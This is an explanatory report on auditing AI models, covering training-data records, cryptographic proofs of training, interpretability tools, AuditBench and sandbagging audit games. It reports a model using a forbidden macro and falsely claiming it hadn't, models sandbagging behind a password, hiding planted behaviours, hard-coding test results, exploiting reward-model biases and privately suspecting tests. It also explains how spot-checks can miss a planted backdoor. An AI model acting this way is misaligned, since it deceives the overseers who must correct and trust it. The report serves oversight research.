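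Whatever its size, the effect limits what auditors can detect by reading the data. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that traits pass through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text, including text that contradicts the trait. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) notes that the signal may lie in which examples survive a filter, in which case an auditor could approve every example and still miss it.

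Madl found that scanning the finished student model for unusually probable tokens could detect a preference for one name when that preference had passed through the model's vocabulary. Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong, passed through the network's internal computation, and four kinds of audit failed to detect it in two model families. Madl concludes that the only remaining option for such cases is to control the teacher model and the training pipeline.

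For every piece of generated data, a developer should record the model and version that produced it and the prompt used. If someone later finds a fault in that model, the developer can use the record to identify every later model that may have inherited it. Such a record would have been useful for Claude Mythos Preview, which was trained on transcripts from a chain of earlier models. No known method can reliably recover this history from the weights of a model trained on generated data.

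### Proving that the records match the model

An outside auditor also has to know that the records are genuine, because a developer could train on one dataset and show the auditor another. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) introduced the "proof of training data", which is any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier that certain data produced certain weights.

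Most schemes rely on cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and finding a different file with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. A developer can publish a hash to commit to a file without revealing it. A hash tree combines the fingerprints of millions of files into one, and the developer can later reveal any one file and prove it belonged to the set. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) used this method to let a verifier choose which training batches to check.

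*SciCheck* (2026) works in the following way:

1. The developer divides the run into segments of a fixed number of steps and saves the weights, optimizer state and list of batches for each.
2. At the end of each epoch, or pass through the data, it publishes one hash covering all the segments.
3. A random draw picks some segments. The developer keeps those and deletes the rest.
4. The verifier restores the start of each chosen segment, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the saved end point.

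The result won't match exactly, because rounding varies slightly on parallel hardware, so the verifier allows a small difference relative to how far the weights moved. *OVIG* (2026) has the developer publish its hashes only after training, but requires it to save states during training and follow a schedule fixed in advance. *Training Witnesses* (2026) commits to the weights, data and optimizer state at every step.

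Random checks catch widespread fraud but can easily miss rare cases, as with the reasoning leaked to graders. If a developer faked one training segment in 10,000, a check of 300 segments would find it only 3% of the time, and one segment might be enough to plant a backdoor. Auditors also need to check the starting point, because a developer could train on private data first and begin the official record from there. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) warns of this and notes that no method at the time had a formal security guarantee.

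Choi and colleagues added two defences. The developer commits to the random seed in advance, so it can't pick a convenient one later. Models also temporarily fit recent training data too closely, so the verifier can treat a record as suspect if a checkpoint does no better than expected on a batch it supposedly just saw. Their methods caught every attack then known from earlier research on such proofs.

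A developer that saved checkpoints but published no hashes could still offer this last test afterwards, but the evidence would be weaker because the developer would have had time to tailor the records. None of these proofs shows that the data was harmless, since even a fully verified dataset could carry a subliminal trait.

### What the records cost

Suppose a developer trains a 100-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens and then runs 100 million reinforcement learning attempts. The developer saves the weights every 10 billion tokens, which makes 1,000 checkpoints. At 20 of these checkpoints, it also saves the full state needed to resume training. Adam, a common training algorithm, keeps two running averages per weight, so the full state takes about 12 bytes per weight, compared with 2 for a compact copy of the weights alone.

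| Record | Assumption | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at 1,000 points | 2 bytes per weight | 200 TB |
| Full training state at 20 points | 12 bytes per weight | 24 TB |
| Training text | 4 bytes per token | 40 TB |
| Scores and grader settings for every attempt | 1 KB each | 0.1 TB |
| Transcripts of 1% of attempts | 10,000 tokens each | 0.04 TB |

The total is about 264 TB, which would cost about $63,000 a year to store at an assumed $20 per terabyte per month. Pretraining would take roughly 4 million GPU-hours, or $8 million at $2 an hour, so a year of storage adds less than 1%. Saving the full state at all 1,000 points would raise the storage cost to about $300,000 a year. A model with a trillion weights and the same schedule would need about 2.3 petabytes.

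Reward logs and transcripts cost almost nothing to store, so there is little financial reason to discard them. Checkpoints take up most of the space, and a developer could delete some of them after a year or two. *SciCheck* saves space by keeping no more than one epoch of checkpoints plus the chosen segments. But language models are often trained on most of their data only once, so one epoch may be nearly the whole run. The deleted checkpoints are also the ones an auditor would need to determine when a behaviour appeared.

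Secrecy is a more serious objection than storage. The data mix, batch order and reward code are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and a list of sources could help people sue over their use. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes running the verifier's software on a computer cluster with no outside connection and no permanent storage. The developer would bring its records there, and only the verdict would leave. Matlin and colleagues add that a map from data to behaviour could also help an attacker choose which data to poison.

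Privacy rules conflict with auditors' need for data. Shen and colleagues leave open how much data to retain and what access trusted auditors should get. They note that investigators may later need logs nobody thought to keep, for instance to check whether a system was unfair to a group that no one had defined. Training transcripts and web pages can contain personal information. If a developer has to erase a document, it can keep the hash, but an auditor can then confirm only that some document was there, without being able to read it.

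## What can be read from a finished model

Even if a developer kept poor records of training or refuses to share them, an auditor who has the weights can run the model on any input, record every activation and change some of them to see what happens. Post-hoc interpretability methods try to turn those numbers into an explanation. If these methods worked well enough, the developer's decisions before training would matter much less.

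### Input attribution

Input attribution estimates how much each part of an input contributed to the output. Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, vary the input many times and record how the output changes (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*). LIME fits a simple model to the results, but that model is valid only for inputs close to the original. SHAP scores each part of the input by its average effect across combinations of the other parts.

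Suppose a model rates a message containing the words "fire" and "smoke" as 90% likely to be urgent. With either word alone the rating stays at 90%, and with neither it falls to 10%. Removing one word at a time would suggest that neither matters. SHAP averages the 80 points that "fire" adds when "smoke" is absent with the zero it adds when "smoke" is present, and does the same for "smoke", so each word gets 40 points of credit.

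A message of 30 words has about a billion such combinations, so the software has to sample them. Messages with missing words may also be unlike anything in the training data, so the model's response to them is a poor guide to how it handled the original. The bigger problem for an auditor is that the scores cover only the input. A model may depend on the same digits whether it gets a sum wrong by accident or on purpose.

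### Probes

A probe looks for one property in a model's activations. A researcher collects examples with and without the property, records the activations at one layer, and trains a small classifier to tell them apart:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights, one for each activation, and b is a learned constant. The function σ turns the weighted sum of the activations, plus b, into a probability p that the property is present. With activations of 2 and −1, weights of 1.5 and 0.5, and a constant of −1, the total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, so p is about 0.82.

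A probe on a layer with 8,192 activations has only 8,193 numbers to learn, and running it takes almost no compute compared with running the model. This helps explain AISI's survey finding that some production systems already use probes.

Probing works only for properties that somebody has thought of in advance and found labelled examples of. A successful probe also shows only that the information can be decoded, and Madsen and colleagues object that the model may never use it. Researchers can check this by adding the probe's direction to the activations and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes.

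Anthropic used probes for emotion concepts in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, built from the model's activations on stories whose characters felt particular emotions. It reports that steering the model along the probes' directions can shift its preferences and behaviour. The readings are still hard to interpret. On 450 questions about the model's own circumstances, they correlated only weakly to moderately (0.18 to 0.46) with the emotions an AI judge found in the written answers. The probes also respond to the emotions of any character in the text, including the user, so a high reading doesn't show whose emotion it is.

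### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to search for thousands of properties at once without naming them first. The method relies on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a layer of a model represents many more of these properties, called features, than it has activations. Under this hypothesis, each feature is a direction, or a particular pattern across all the layer's activations, and only a few features are active at any moment.

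The autoencoder turns a list of activations x into a much longer list of feature strengths z, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from z. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard loss, averaged over many lists of activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, x̂. The second adds up the feature strengths and multiplies the sum by λ, which the researcher chooses to set how strongly to penalise using many features. If the squared error is 0.5, three features are active with strengths 2, 1 and 0.5, and λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.85. For one layer of Gemma 2 2B, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with 73,728 features, 32 times the number of activations.

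A person or another AI model then names each feature after looking at the texts that activate it most. The loss does not reward features for being understandable to people, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. A name can also fit the texts well but describe something that only tends to occur alongside what the feature does.

To test whether the features are real, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features packed into 100 numbers. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, four leading designs all captured about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%. The designs found almost only the most common features, which is a serious gap if the auditor is looking for a rare one.

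The researchers also tested real activations, whose true features are unknown. They compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed or restricted important parts to random values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 on an automated test of feature interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at detecting specific concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 at making targeted changes to the model's knowledge.

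These results are stronger evidence against the tests than against the autoencoders. One of the restricted versions wasn't wholly random, because it could still move each direction as long as its cosine similarity to its random start stayed at 0.8 or more. Each direction could therefore reach a similarity of up to about 0.6 with a learned direction. But a developer who cites a good score on these tests hasn't shown that the features are the ones the model uses.

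### Circuit tracing

Circuit tracing produces a graph of which features influenced which between an input and an output. Šekrst and Geld describe an example from Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed a feature for Texas becoming active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

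This is a good test because it could have proved the explanation wrong. The weak point is that researchers get the graph from a replacement model, which they train to imitate the original using parts that people can inspect. The features belong to the replacement, and two networks can give the same outputs while working differently. Changing the original and checking its answer reduces this problem, since an explanation that fits only the replacement will tend to predict effects that don't appear in the original.

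Analyzing each prompt also takes a lot of human work. Gao and colleagues add that the results of such interventions are too detailed to combine easily into a general account of how a model behaves. An auditor can therefore use circuit tracing to check a suspicion about one answer, but not to search a model for faults that nobody suspects.

### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026 researchers at Anthropic published a method that produces explanations in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to explain. One, the verbalizer V, receives a list of activations h and writes a short description. The other, the reconstructor R, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. Training reduces the error of the round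 trip:

loss = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Nobody can check directly whether a description is accurate, because nobody knows what the activations encode. In Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, the researchers therefore count a description as good if the activations can be accurately reconstructed from it. This criterion alone could produce a private code, so they first train both copies on summaries written by Claude and then penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far from that style. The finished autoencoders recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowers this only slightly, which is evidence against a private code.

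The descriptions often contain invented details. For a text about a Korean dynasty, a description may name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes are more reliable than details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring tokens. But they could check only claims about the text, whereas an auditor mostly wants to know about the model's reasoning.

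Šekrst and Geld make the more basic objection that a description can identify an activation without explaining what it does, just as a passport number identifies a person without describing them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have a partial answer, because they can edit a description, rebuild the activations from both versions and add the difference to the model. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number but told it that even numbers earned a reward, and it nearly always gave an even one. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, it gave odd numbers much more often. This is good evidence that the state affects the choice. Šekrst and Geld accept that, but say the state could represent the instructions without being a belief about them.

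The method also requires a lot of compute. It generates about 500 tokens for each activation it explains, so explaining one activation per token in a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens.

### Reasoning that the text left out

The best argument for post-hoc methods is that they work on the models people use, so a developer doesn't have to accept a weaker model or repeat any training. These methods have also revealed things that the chain of thought did not.

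While auditing Mythos Preview before its release, Anthropic found a case where the model had been told to complete a task without macros. The model used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it hadn't. Its written reasoning didn't mention this, but the natural language autoencoder described the line as a trick to mislead a grader. Anthropic later reported that, according to its interpretability analyses, Claude Mythos 5 is aware during its occasional reckless actions that they are transgressive.

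Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the method could detect a model's unspoken suspicion that it was being tested. They read 50 random activations from each transcript and looked for references to an evaluation. On 10 of 16 tests, they found one in more than 5% of Opus 4.6's transcripts, and on seven of those ten the model had never raised the possibility in writing. The rate for ordinary coding sessions was 4%. Such references became more common when the researchers pushed the model's activations towards the idea of being tested, and generally less common when they made the prompts more realistic.

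Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing artificial-looking prompts would respond in the same way, so these experiments don't prove that the model believed it was in a test. On a test of whether the model would blackmail someone, the method also detected less suspicion than the model had openly written down, apparently because the 50 random tokens seldom fell in the right place.

The method also helped find the cause of a fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The autoencoder's descriptions showed the model treating the user as a Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian, which led the researchers to suspect a particular mistake in the training data. They later found that mistake. Someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in their original languages. The researchers could confirm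 this only because Anthropic had kept the data.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) shows that descriptions of a model's activations can contain information the model fails to give when asked. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book, or the native language of someone writing in English. It usually did better when it read descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than when it read the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so the advantage of reading descriptions may shrink as models improve.

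### AuditBench

In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say it is unclear whether current methods for studying a model's internals are good enough to catch the failures that behavioural tests miss. Successes in real audits don't show how much the auditor missed, so researchers test these methods by planting a fault in a model and asking someone who doesn't know what the fault is to find it.

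In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. They taught each behaviour to some models through example conversations and to others through documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by showing them good responses to imitate or by using a method called KTO, which also penalised confessions.

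An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and usually had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any was right.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, where the model continues plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling, where the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
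| Prefilling, where the agent supplies the opening words of the answer | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't look inside the model. They did well only when a second AI model wrote a varied set of prompts for them. When the agent wrote its own prompts, the success rate was about 35%, no better than with chat alone.

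The five tools that read or change activations helped with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confessing. They made no real difference for models trained on conversations, and lowered success by three to four percentage points for models trained with KTO. In one case, the agent discovered a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with sparse autoencoders, 1 of 16 without them, and 15 of 16 using text completion with prepared prompts.

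The agent was part of the problem. In one model, which cheats on impossible programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results, the autoencoder found features for competitive programming, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles. Steering towards honesty made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. A better agent might learn more from the same tools. However, the planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, because such narrow training leaves clear traces in the activations.

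Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got a better result from natural language autoencoders. They studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that an earlier team had trained to exploit known biases in reward models, which score answers during training. An agent with a natural language autoencoder could identify this motive without seeing any training data, while sparse autoencoders didn't help. But the researchers placed the autoencoder at a layer where earlier work had located the relevant feature. Autoencoders at a later layer didn't mention reward models, and an auditor of a new model wouldn't know which layer to use.

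### The sandbagging games

Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that AISI ran with the research groups FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models and made two of them, Cedar and Oak, sandbag unless the prompt contained a hidden password. The blue team had to identify which two were sandbagging.

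In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes for deception. In the second phase, it had 80 more hours and could train the models. The table shows how likely the team thought each model was to be sandbagging. A verdict counted as correct if that probability was at least 90% for a model that was sandbagging, or at most 50% for one that was not.

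| Model | Truth | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on one hacking task | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent | 95% | 95% |

The team judged one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it said it was confident that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. The red team had trained Cedar to copy the answers of a weaker model, so its mistakes looked unintentional.

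The probes had pointed to Cedar, and were probably the best tool of the first phase. The blue team understandably didn't trust them, because the red team had taught Baobab and Oak to use too many double negatives, and this habit set the probes off. The blue team could see this happening but had no way to correct for it. It tried sparse autoencoders only after the game, when they picked out some suspicious features. It isn't clear that a team that didn't already know the answers would have reached the right verdict with them.

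Training worked best. One correct answer to a test question was enough to restore the full performance of both sandbaggers, although the team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking task during the game. The training also raised Baobab's score on a hard science test by 10 percentage points. The method is therefore better at removing sandbagging than at proving it occurred.

In some ways, the game was harder for the blue team than a real audit might be. The red team had deliberately built the models to deceive, whereas a model that came to sandbag by itself might reason about it in writing. The rules also stopped the blue team from finding out which models the five came from, because a comparison with the originals would have exposed the drop in performance. In a real audit, a saved checkpoint from before the suspect training could provide that comparison. The game was easier in another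 way, because the rules stopped the red team from training its models against tools that read activations.

### When several explanations fit

Even a skilled auditor with good tools may find more than one explanation that passes every test. Suppose a network outputs "yes" when exactly one of two statements is true. It might check that at least one is true and that they aren't both true. Or it might check whether only the first is true or only the second is. Both procedures give the same answer in every case, so an auditor can't tell from the network's behaviour which one it uses.

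Inspecting a finished model doesn't always yield a single explanation of how it works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues trained networks on simple logical tasks, small enough to search exhaustively for explanations. They found different circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and several interpretations that fitted a single circuit. When they started with a possible procedure and looked for it in the network, different procedures could match, and one procedure could match different parts of the network. All of these explanations passed the usual tests, including those that change the activations.

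This property, called non-identifiability, is a problem for anyone who wants the one true explanation of a model, but it may matter less for an audit. If every explanation that fits predicts that the model will refuse to help with a cyberattack, the auditor doesn't need to choose between them. But two explanations can agree on every input the auditor tried and disagree on one that comes up later. Stricter tests could rule out some explanations, though nobody knows how many would remain for a large language model.

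### Questions that are hard for general networks

Some explanations are hard to calculate even when it is clear what would count as correct. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) studied models with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no answer. One of their questions was whether changing at most k inputs could change the answer, which a rejected loan applicant might want to know.

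For a linear model, it is easy to find the fewest inputs that must change to reverse the output. Suppose a model adds 3 points for the first input, 2 for the second and 1 for the third, and outputs yes if the total is at least 3.5. With all three inputs on, the total is 6. We start by turning off the input with the most points, which lowers the total to 3, so one change is enough to make the output no. The same strategy works with thousands of inputs. There is also a fast method for decision trees.

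Barceló and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete for networks with several layers. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no method can solve every case in time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. Trying every possibility quickly becomes impractical, since there are about 75 billion ways to choose 10 inputs out of 60.

Simple models don't do better on every question. Finding the smallest set of inputs that guarantees an answer is easy for linear models, hard for the class of decision diagrams that Barceló and colleagues studied, which includes decision trees, and harder still for networks. They also show that, on a finer measure of difficulty, shallow networks are easier to explain than deep ones.

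The theorem is about the worst case, so there could still be fast methods that work on most of the networks people train, or that give approximate answers. It also concerns exact questions about inputs and outputs, which differ from an auditor's question of whether a model is hiding something.

A developer can also make the hard cases rarer. Xiao and colleagues, for example, trained image classifiers to be faster to verify. Verification here means checking whether any small change to an image could change the classifier's answer, which is closely related to this problem. The general problem remained as hard as ever, but the check became manageable for most images on one of their small networks.

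### Limits of the tools and limits of the model

An auditor can wait for a better tool if a method fails because the current one is poor, but waiting won't help if the method fails because of how the developer built or trained the model. The table roughly separates these two kinds of failure.

| What goes wrong | Where the limit lies | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| A natural language autoencoder misses what other layers contain | Tool | Giving it activations from many layers |
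| Its descriptions include invented details | Tool | Rewarding true claims late in its training |
| A sparse autoencoder misses rare features | Mostly the tool | A different training loss |
| The investigator overlooks good evidence | Investigator | A more capable agent, or prepared prompts |
| The model has learned not to reveal a behaviour | Training of the model | Further training, or a comparison with an earlier checkpoint |
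| The activations don't contain the information | The model itself | A different source of evidence |
| An exact answer takes too long to calculate | Type of model, in the worst case | Approximation, or training the model for verification |

Bazzani and Mossing tried the first two remedies, and both worked to some extent. An autoencoder that reads many layers was better at discovering a word that researchers had trained a model to keep secret. Rewarding true claims in a short final stage of training made the descriptions more accurate, but using the same reward throughout training made them vague.

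Every score rose over the first 100 steps of training the autoencoder, but further training made its descriptions less useful for identifying a book's period or the method a model had used on a mathematics problem, even as the reconstructions kept improving. The information was evidently in the activations, since the autoencoder had reported it earlier, but mentioning it may not have helped the reconstruction enough for the autoencoder to keep doing so. This looks like a fault in the training objective, which researchers can change.

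Other scores didn't improve with anything Bazzani and Mossing tried. In one test, Qwen3-8B saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When it got the last question wrong, the autoencoder's description was supposed to reveal whether the mark had caused the mistake. Neither longer training nor the improved designs helped. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the mark. An auditor can find that out by removing the mark and running the model again, but there is no equally simple experiment for a hidden aim that appears only in circumstances the auditor hasn't thought of.

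AuditBench isolates the effect of training because it uses the same base model, behaviours and tools throughout. Averaged across the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing. It succeeded in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had KTO training. The developer's choices during post-training therefore more than halved the chance of finding the same faults. For the hardest group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. All of those choices came after pretraining, so a rule about them would only have to be in place before post-training starts.

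## Models built to be interpretable

The tools for studying finished models are all meant to explain something that nobody designed to be explained. In the 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models rather than depend on such explanations.

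### Rudin's argument

If a simple explanation agrees with a complicated model in 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and a defendant or patient cannot tell which group they are in. An explanation that agreed in every case could replace the complicated model.

Rudin thought complicated models often predict no better than simple ones from tables of meaningful facts, such as criminal records, although better prediction is the usual argument for them. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending, uses more than a hundred pieces of information. Rudin compared it with a three-rule model that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. The three-rule model was about as accurate as COMPAS. A judge can apply it by hand, and a defendant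 can object to it, for instance because it treats men and women differently.

Rudin also expected simple models to exist for a more general reason. For many problems, a large number of quite different models predict about equally well, so there is a good chance that at least one of them is simple.

Few people thought this applied to language models. Unlike a column in a criminal record, a single token means little without its context, and no short list of rules can write a paragraph. Language models also improved mainly by getting bigger, with no constraint on their internals. Many researchers assumed that forcing a model to use concepts people understand would make it worse.

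### An early attempt and its warning

In 2022 researchers at Anthropic tried changing one component of the transformer to make its neurons easier to read. A neuron is a single unit in a layer, and in ordinary models many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The new component, called a softmax linear unit, makes the neurons in a layer compete:

output of neuron i = xᵢ × e^xᵢ / (sum of e^xⱼ over all neurons in the layer)

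If four neurons receive inputs of 4, 1, 1 and 1, their outputs are about 3.48, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04. This keeps most of the strong signal and almost none of the weak ones, so the model can't easily spread a concept over many faintly active neurons.

More neurons then responded to a single understandable concept, and the model predicted text as well as before. But to match that performance, Anthropic had to add a step that rescales the layer's outputs to a standard size. Rescaling can amplify faint signals again, so the model may have kept using the combinations that the competition was meant to remove. The researchers warned that they might have made some features more readable by hiding others more deeply. Counting the readable neurons can't show whether this happened, because the count goes up either way. Anyone testing such a design also needs to measure how much of the model's behaviour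 the readable parts leave unexplained.

### Weight-sparse transformers

A more drastic approach is to remove most of the connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes small models trained at OpenAI in which nearly all the weights are zero. A zero weight is a missing connection, so each neuron has only a few inputs and outputs. This makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

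Training begins with a dense network. After every update, the software keeps the largest weights in each matrix, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero. If it were keeping two weights from a matrix containing 0.9, −0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, it would keep 0.9 and −0.7. The share of weights kept usually shrinks over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A weight set to zero can come back if a later update makes it large enough.

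The researchers also let only about a quarter of the activations be nonzero at any point. The one part they left dense is a table that adjusts the prediction based only on the latest token. The table is easy to understand, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens commonly follow which.

Gao and colleagues trained all the models on Python code. To measure how readable the models were, they wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could perform it alone. They deleted parts of the model by freezing each one at its average activation, until the loss on the task reached 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 86% for the right answer.

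The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. When the researchers deleted the circuit and left the rest of the network alone, the model did badly at the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient, at least by this test.

### How one circuit closes a string

In Python, a piece of text that opens with a single quotation mark has to close with one, and the same goes for double marks. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections, few enough to describe completely:

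1. At the opening mark, one neuron becomes active for either kind of mark. It records only that a quotation has started.
2. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
3. When the model is about to close the string, an attention head (a component that copies information between tokens) looks back for the token where the first neuron was active.
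4. The head copies the second neuron's value from that token. A positive value makes a double mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single mark more likely.

In a harder task, the model has to decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign that one list sits inside another.

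This explanation predicts two mistakes. An unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment should make the model treat a simple list as nested. Great length should make it treat a nested list as simple, because two opening brackets average 0.1 over 20 tokens but 0.01 over 200. Both mistakes occurred in the complete model, and dense models of similar ability also made the second. This is better evidence than the size of the circuit, because the researchers used the explanation to predict behaviour they hadn't yet seen.

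Gao and colleagues got these results by choosing three circuits that looked simple and spending about a day on each. In the string circuit, the four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. In the bracket circuit, the six main channels have 283 connections, and parts left out of the simplified description add another 1,217. The researchers think they could have found the string circuit without a task to guide them, but probably not the bracket circuit. An auditor looking for an unknown fault would not have a task as a guide.

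### How many weights have a description

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim dropped the tasks and asked whether a short rule could describe when a single weight matters, across all the text a model normally handles.

They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then proposed up to 100 rules for those places, each written as a short computer program. One weight in the code model, for example, mattered when the current token was "import" or "from". To score a rule, the researchers switched the weight back on only where the rule applied, and then only where it didn't:

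recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight on only where the rule applies − normal loss) / (loss with the weight off − normal loss)

Suppose the normal loss is 2.3400 and switching the weight off raises it to 2.3410. If switching the weight back on only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.3401, that recovers 0.9 of the increase. If switching it on only where the rule doesn't apply lowers the loss to 2.3409, that recovers 0.1. The rule's score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.1, which is also 0.9. A rule needed a score of at least 0.75 to pass and could apply to no more than half of all tokens, since a rule that applies everywhere would recover the whole effect without describing anything.

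The summary result is that 12% to 31% of the weights in sparse models have a usable description. The more detailed results depend heavily on how strict the test is. The table covers only nonzero weights:

| Model | Rule tested on the text it came from | Rule tested on new text | Rule reliable across ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse model of Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
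| Dense model of simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

On the strictest test, most of the weights in the sparse models still have no reliable description. Among the weights with the largest effect on these models' predictions, about a quarter passed. But the sparse models do much better than the dense ones, and the gap widens as the test gets harder. The two story models share the same architecture, so sparsity probably explains the difference between them.

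Looking at single weights also revealed distinctions that looking at neurons would miss. One neuron in the code model responds to numbers, but its nine incoming weights had separate descriptions, including one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

This kind of description covers when a weight matters but not what it computes. The rules rarely used more than two or three neighbouring tokens and couldn't express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person", so the method may also have missed weights with a clear but more complicated role.

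### Why sparse models stay small

At a fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the model worse. Gao and colleagues found that they could get both smaller circuits and a better model by making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same, because the model then had more places to put each connection. But they had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and on complicated tasks, concepts were still partly spread over several components.

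The larger obstacle is that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, for both training and use, as a dense model of similar ability. AI chips get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second this way, and about 60 trillion on everything else. Scattered nonzero weights don't form solid blocks, so the chip either wastes operations on zeros or uses its slower circuits.

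The earlier estimate of storage costs used a 100-billion-parameter model with an $8 million pretraining run. If the same ratio held at that size, a sparse model of equal ability would cost $800 million to $8 billion to pretrain. Better software would help, but Gao and colleagues believe that sparse models of this kind will probably never be as efficient as dense ones. They hope instead to build readable models up to about the level of GPT-3, or to connect a sparse model to a dense one through trained "bridges" and use the sparse model to study the dense one.

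The circuits may also not be faithful. Freezing a part at its average removes its variation, but a stricter test replaces its activation with values it takes on other inputs, and the circuits do worse on that test. Drori (2026), who trained the story models in the table, has argued that weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful. The correct predictions about brackets are some evidence that one circuit is faithful, but they don't show that the others are.

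### Steerling-8B and its concepts

Guide Labs added one readable layer at the end of Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model it described in August 2026. This takes fewer resources than simplifying the whole network. The company has a commercial interest in the results, since it sells interpretable models and has built a product called Clarity around this one.

The design is a form of concept bottleneck, which Koh and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2020. A bottleneck model for identifying birds first predicts features such as wing colour and beak shape, then uses only those predictions to name the species. If the model gets the wing colour wrong, a person can correct it and see how the predicted species changes.

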